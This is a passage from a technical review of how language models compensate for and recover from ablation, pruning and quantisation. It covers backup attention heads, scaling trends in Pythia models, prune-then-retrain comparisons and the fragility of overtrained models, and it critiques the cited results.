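An outcome is overdetermined if either of two parts would be enough to produce it. Deleting only one of them then doesn't change the outcome, so an experimenter who tests each part separately might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

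A model can keep its answer after losing a part even if no other part compensates. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero. The score starts at −1, and two parts each add 2, for a total of 3. Deleting either part leaves a score of 1 and the same answer, although the other part still adds only 2. Deleting both leaves −1 and changes the answer. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that in such cases swaps and deletions can also give conflicting evidence about whether a part matters. If both parts add nothing on a second input, its score is −1. Copying over either part's value from the first input raises that score to 1 and changes the answer, even though deleting that part on the first input does not.

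Measuring the score instead of the answer removes the puzzle in this example, since the separate deletions cost 2 each and the joint deletion costs 4. For real backups, the joint loss is larger than the sum. The ratio of the two helps to distinguish different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B contribute independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
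| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Gong and colleagues report that deleting the name movers and the backups together in GPT-2 Small did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest, which is the pattern that hidden backups produce.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports that removing Geneformer features together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, with ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. If one feature could take over for another, we would expect the joint effect to exceed the sum, but it did so in only 0.14% of about 5,000 measurements of later features. The ratios are evidence that the features overlap, though ratios below 1 can also arise when features act in sequence on the same pathway or when the damage approaches a ceiling.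 They do not show that one feature can replace another.

Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a set of heads already known to be important. They delete this set, then delete each remaining head in turn, and rank the remaining heads by how much more damage each deletion does than it did in the intact model. This ranking placed a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

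When they started from 16 other sets of three heads whose deletion did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. The method was much less accurate in 12 tests on other sets of heads and prompts, where the rank correlation between its scores and directly measured repair averaged only 0.12.

Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing entire circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and then searching for replacements. In four models, the search found almost nothing that could do the same job, though it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many parts.

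### Do larger models compensate more?

If compensation depended on spare parameters, we might expect larger models to compensate more. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the name task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They deleted enough retrieval heads in each model to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then measured how much of that reduction reached the output. The last column is calculated from the other two.

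| Model size (parameters) | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models restored more than they had lost, so their margins rose slightly after the deletion. The larger ones restored less than half of what they had lost. This looks more like a drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline, but with only one training run at each size, it is hard to know where the drop lies.

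One reason is that the larger models had less suppression to remove. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the suppressing heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Backup heads still helped in the largest model, since the loss increased by 0.30 logits when they were held at their normal outputs. But the response in that model involved 34 heads, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may have partly cancelled it.

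They saw a similar trend when they damaged the retrieval heads by storing each weight in only 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In a second model family, OPT, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

These results are evidence against a simple link between model size and compensation, although they cover only one task. They don't show that larger models are more fragile overall. The 12-billion-parameter model has 389 retrieval heads and the 410-million-parameter model has 98, so losing a single head may matter less in the larger model even if its other parts compensate little.

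## When does retraining restore what was deleted?

Unlike compensation, retraining changes the surviving weights, so a network can regain an ability even if nothing made up for the deletion at first. Recovery is therefore more common with retraining, but it is harder to tell where the recovered ability came from.

### The experiment and its controls

Pruning means deleting weights, units or layers from a trained network, usually to make it smaller. In a prune-then-train experiment, researchers measure a trained network's performance, prune it, measure the damage, train what is left and measure again.

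The score after retraining can be misleading, because the extra training might have improved the intact network too. Suppose a network scores 70, falls to 40 after pruning and reaches 72 after retraining. If the intact network would have reached 80 with the same training, the pruned one is still 8 points behind, even though it now scores higher than it did before pruning.

*Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) controls for this in models that read images. It deletes part of the image input rather than weights, but the same design would work for weights. Two copies of a model get the same extra training, the first with the deletion in place and the second without it. Testing both copies with the deletion shows how much the model gained by adapting to it, since both have seen the same data. Testing the second copy on complete inputs shows how high the score could have gone.

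Deleting the same number of parts at random shows whether the experimenter's choice of parts mattered. Training a network with the same shape as the pruned one from scratch shows whether the surviving weights helped.

### Two ways to regain the same accuracy

Suppose a network has to output 3x, and unit A does this by computing x and passing it on with a weight of 3. Unit B also computes x, but its outgoing weight is zero. If an experimenter deletes A, retraining only has to raise B's outgoing weight to 3, because B already computes x. If B instead computed something unrelated, retraining would also have to change its incoming weights until it computed x. The retrained network outputs 3x in both cases, so the experimenter cannot tell from its accuracy whether B already computed x or had to learn it.

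Fast recovery is only weak evidence that retraining restored deleted knowledge, because a network can also learn an easy task quickly from scratch. The score may also have dropped for a reason other than lost knowledge. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and retrained them on 1.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on general instructions helped at least as much as training on school mathematics problems, even when the test was school mathematics. The researchers suggest that the pruned models had partly lost the ability to answer in the expected form, in which case retraining can raise a mathematics score without restoring mathematical knowledge.

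During their retraining, the pruned model also learned to match the predictions of a larger teacher model, Gemma 3 12B. Some of what a model regains this way may come from the teacher.

### Relearning place names

Lo and colleagues examined where retrained networks represented a concept that had been deleted. They removed the half of a DistilBERT model's neurons most specific to place names, and the model nearly recovered in two epochs of retraining. After eight epochs, its F1 score was 0.928, slightly below the original 0.937.

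Recovery in two epochs is not clearly fast, because the original training on this task took only three. DistilBERT had also already learned from a large body of text, and the deletion left half of its neurons in place. To test whether the surviving neurons retained information about the task, one could delete the same neurons before the model first learned it and check whether learning then took longer than two epochs.

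The results for DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters, show why the other controls matter:

| F1 score | Place-name neurons deleted | Random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Both networks ended above their scores from before the deletion, so the intact model had not finished learning and part of the apparent recovery is ordinary learning. Random deletion did far more damage than deleting the place-name neurons, so it left more to recover. Lo and colleagues describe recovery as slower after random deletion, but that network gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069).

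The random deletion may have done more damage because it removed more neurons from the first of the seven layers that Lo and colleagues list. Every later layer depends on that layer's output. At most 1% of the top place-name neurons were in it, so the targeted deletion left it almost intact, while random deletion would have removed about half of it.

In DistilBERT, the concept reappeared mainly in the middle layers. The last layer's share of the top place-name neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. The results for the other models are less clear. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11%. For DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues report a fall from 26% to 8%, but in their table for the random deletion, the intact model's share is only 7%. Two columns may have been swapped in one of the tables, in which case the concept did not move to earlier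 layers in that model.

Some neurons seem to have combined their old and new roles. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" had returned, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with related meanings are primed to take over a deleted concept. But they warn against drawing a definite link, because most neurons in DistilGPT2 kept related meanings whether or not they had picked up place names. Deleting the newly responsive neurons would show whether the retrained model depends on them.

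### Comparison with small models trained from scratch

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared large-scale pruned models with small models trained from scratch. (This is Yufeng Xu, not the Yongzhong Xu who wrote the grokking studies.) They trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B design on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its parameters in several ways, and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion. They also trained networks of the same shapes from random weights, either on those 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading.

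| What they removed | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron method) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels and heads (FLAP method) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Layers, channels and heads | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Individual weights (Wanda method) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
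| Individual weights (SparseGPT method) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

After the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned models outscored models trained from scratch by 3.7 to 8.8 points, so the surviving weights clearly helped. The comparison with 250 billion tokens is stricter because it also counts the original model's training. In that comparison, the models trained from scratch beat those that had lost whole layers, but not those that had lost individual weights. Xu and colleagues conclude that only fine-grained pruning preserves knowledge that extra training cannot replace.

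The table supports this less clearly than the paper suggests. The largest lead over training from scratch on 250 billion tokens, 1.4 points, came from a method that removes whole channels and heads. The errors given for the eight tests imply an uncertainty of about 0.4 points in each average, and each model was trained only once. A network with a fixed pattern of missing weights is also hard to train from scratch, so the comparison may make fine-grained pruning look better than it is. The best model trained from scratch without missing weights reached 67.5%, 0.6 points below the best pruned model.

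The advantage of pruning over training from scratch shrinks as retraining gets longer or the deletion gets larger. Xu and colleagues removed 81% of the parameters, which left two of 32 layers when they pruned by depth. After retraining, the pruned models did about as well as models trained from scratch with the same 50 billion tokens. Retraining after such a large deletion is close to learning from nothing, even though the model's accuracy still rises.

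### Do larger models recover better?

*Train Large, Then Compress* (Li, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) gave early and influential evidence that spare parameters help networks recover from deletion. The researchers pretrained RoBERTa models of different sizes for the same length of time and taught them to judge whether one sentence implies another. They then removed the smallest 15% of the weights and retrained until accuracy was back to 99.5% of its original value or one epoch had passed, repeating this until up to 90% of the weights were gone. Larger models could lose a larger share of their weights and still recover. They were also more accurate than smaller models with the same number of weights left.

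Their result covers one kind of ability, judging pairs of sentences. This probably needs much less of a language model than general knowledge does, so these models may have had many spare parameters. Depth mattered as well as size. A model with 24 layers usually withstood pruning better than one with 12 wider layers.

Later studies of larger language models measure different things and don't give one simple answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, pruned six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, usually by 15–35%, and retrained them on 0.5 or 1 billion tokens. They fitted the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of the intact model, with a formula of this form:

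excess loss = (ρᵃ / Nᵇ) × (c / Dᵈ + terms that do not depend on D)

Here ρ is the fraction removed, N is the original number of parameters, D is the number of retraining tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Only the term with D shrinks during retraining, and it is divided by Nᵇ, so retraining improves larger models less. Loss did fall faster in smaller models.

A flatter curve could mean that larger models recover more slowly or that they lost less to begin with. The comparison also favours small models, because half a billion tokens gives a 1-billion-parameter model four times as much retraining per parameter as a billion tokens gives an 8-billion-parameter model. When Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to small models and applied it to larger ones, it predicted the slope of the curve reasonably well but often got the loss itself wrong.

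Larger models seem to depend less on exactly which weights they lose. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares removing weights by size alone with more careful ways of choosing which to remove. The careful methods do much better if the surviving weights are left unadjusted. If those weights are adjusted so that each part of the network reproduces its original output, the difference between methods disappears as models grow. Many different subsets of a large model's weights can therefore do nearly the same job, as we would expect if large models have spare capacity.

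Small models also recover with retraining. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports clear improvements on mathematics and code in Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### How much retraining does recovery take?

Networks need more retraining when more of their parameters are removed, though the amount also depends on what researchers count as recovery. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), retraining on 5% of the data gave over 90% of the performance that retraining on all of it gave, as long as no more than 45% of the parameters had been removed. At 60% the gap widened, and the paper describes recovery as turning into "a re-learning task". The 90% includes any performance that survived the pruning, so retraining may have repaired a much smaller share of the damage.

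*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) tracks accuracy and perplexity while removing 20% of LLaMA-7B and of a 16-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on test questions levelled off within about 10 million tokens. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was still improving at up to 60 million tokens, so judging recovery by accuracy alone would have meant declaring it complete much too early.

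Salim and colleagues raised average scores by at most about one percentage point using 1.5 million tokens. Xu and colleagues used over 30,000 times as many, so the two studies do not conflict.

### When long training has used up the slack

Two models of the same size can have different amounts of spare capacity if one has learned more. Researchers often use the number of training tokens per parameter as a rough measure of this. A ratio of about 20 makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, but Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter.

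Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, studied the damage from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so rounds it. They trained language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights. The increase in loss followed

damage = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/k)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits, and the rest are fitted constants. The exponents a and b were similar. If they were equal, a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data would suffer exactly the same damage. Size protects a model only if its training data does not grow in step.

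Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so that an error in any weight does more harm. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar trend in the Pythia models, where the damage grew in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power of 0.53. Training on ten times as many tokens would therefore make the damage about 3.4 times as large.

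This does not contradict the finding by Gupta and colleagues that, in larger Pythia models, the rest of the model offset a smaller share of the rounding damage to certain heads. If the total damage is small, the amount that reaches the output can also be small, even when it is a large share of the total.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that long training can also make later training less successful. They took saved versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its training and taught each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at this than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, although it was the better model beforehand. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 tokens per parameter.

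To check this under more controlled conditions, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more harm to models that had seen more tokens. These models also lost more of their original abilities when trained further on new tasks at a fixed learning rate.

By contrast, Li and colleagues reported in 2020 that the damage from rounding weights to 4 bits changed a lot with model size but hardly at all with more pretraining. However, their longer runs repeated the same 3.4 billion words, and repetition may add less information than new text.

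*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) raises a stronger objection. It reports that quantisation did similar damage to models trained on anywhere from 10 to 100 billion tokens, once their learning rate had fallen to its final value. The damage rose sharply as the learning rate fell, however long training had lasted. Saved versions from a single run usually differ in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens, so some of the apparent effect of long training may come from the learning rate. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem in their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run.

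These results suggest that size alone does not protect a network, since a model of fixed size can become more fragile as it learns more. They do not yet show that spare capacity determines recovery. Rounding and noise change weights without deleting them, and Springer and colleagues leave pruning to later work. In their theory, sensitivity also grows because the network gradually learns new features, which does not necessarily mean that it has run out of spare capacity.

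Fragility could even have little effect on the final outcome of retraining, because a model that loses more at first can still catch up if it trains on the same kind of text as before. One could test this by training models of one size on 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter, deleting the same quarter of each, and comparing them with intact copies after equal retraining. Repeating the test on a larger model at the same ratios would separate the effect of size from that of slack.

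### Does pruning more than 10% cause a sharp drop?

In the multi-task study, Yongzhong Xu predicts that pruning more than about 10% of a network's "transverse capacity" will sharply harm generalisation. Xu doesn't say how to measure this capacity in a pruned network. Since nearly all of the parameter space is transverse, the most natural reading of the threshold is about 10% of the weights.

On that reading, the prediction fails for language models. Salim and colleagues removed 10% to 70% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and found that scores for knowledge and reasoning fell roughly in a straight line, with over half of the original accuracy remaining after 50% was removed. Instruction following declined much earlier, with the score on one test dropping from 0.74 to 0.41 by the time 30% was removed, but 10% does not stand out in their results. The prediction should also be more likely to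 hold for a model of this kind, because its very long training would have left it little spare capacity.

Retraining makes a threshold at 10% even less plausible. Li and colleagues could remove 45% of the weights with only one or two extra epochs of training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen code model, the versions that had lost 10% or 15% did better after retraining than the version that had lost 5%. This difference is probably noise, but it is hard to reconcile with a sharp drop in performance at 10%.

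However, Xu's 10% threshold came from an intervention very different from pruning. Deleting 10% of the transverse gradient at every step slightly weakens almost every direction in a network that has not yet generalised. Pruning 10% of the weights from a trained network removes some directions entirely but leaves the others at full strength, and retraining then follows the full gradient of every surviving weight. A language model also improves gradually on many abilities at once, so a delay in learning would appear as a slightly higher loss, whereas a grokking run that misses its step budget counts as a complete failure.

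The closest test would be to set 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of a grokking network's weights to zero soon after it has memorised its examples, keep them at zero, and continue training with the full gradient over many seeds. If the share of successful runs dropped sharply near 10%, Xu's threshold would apply to more than gradient deletion.
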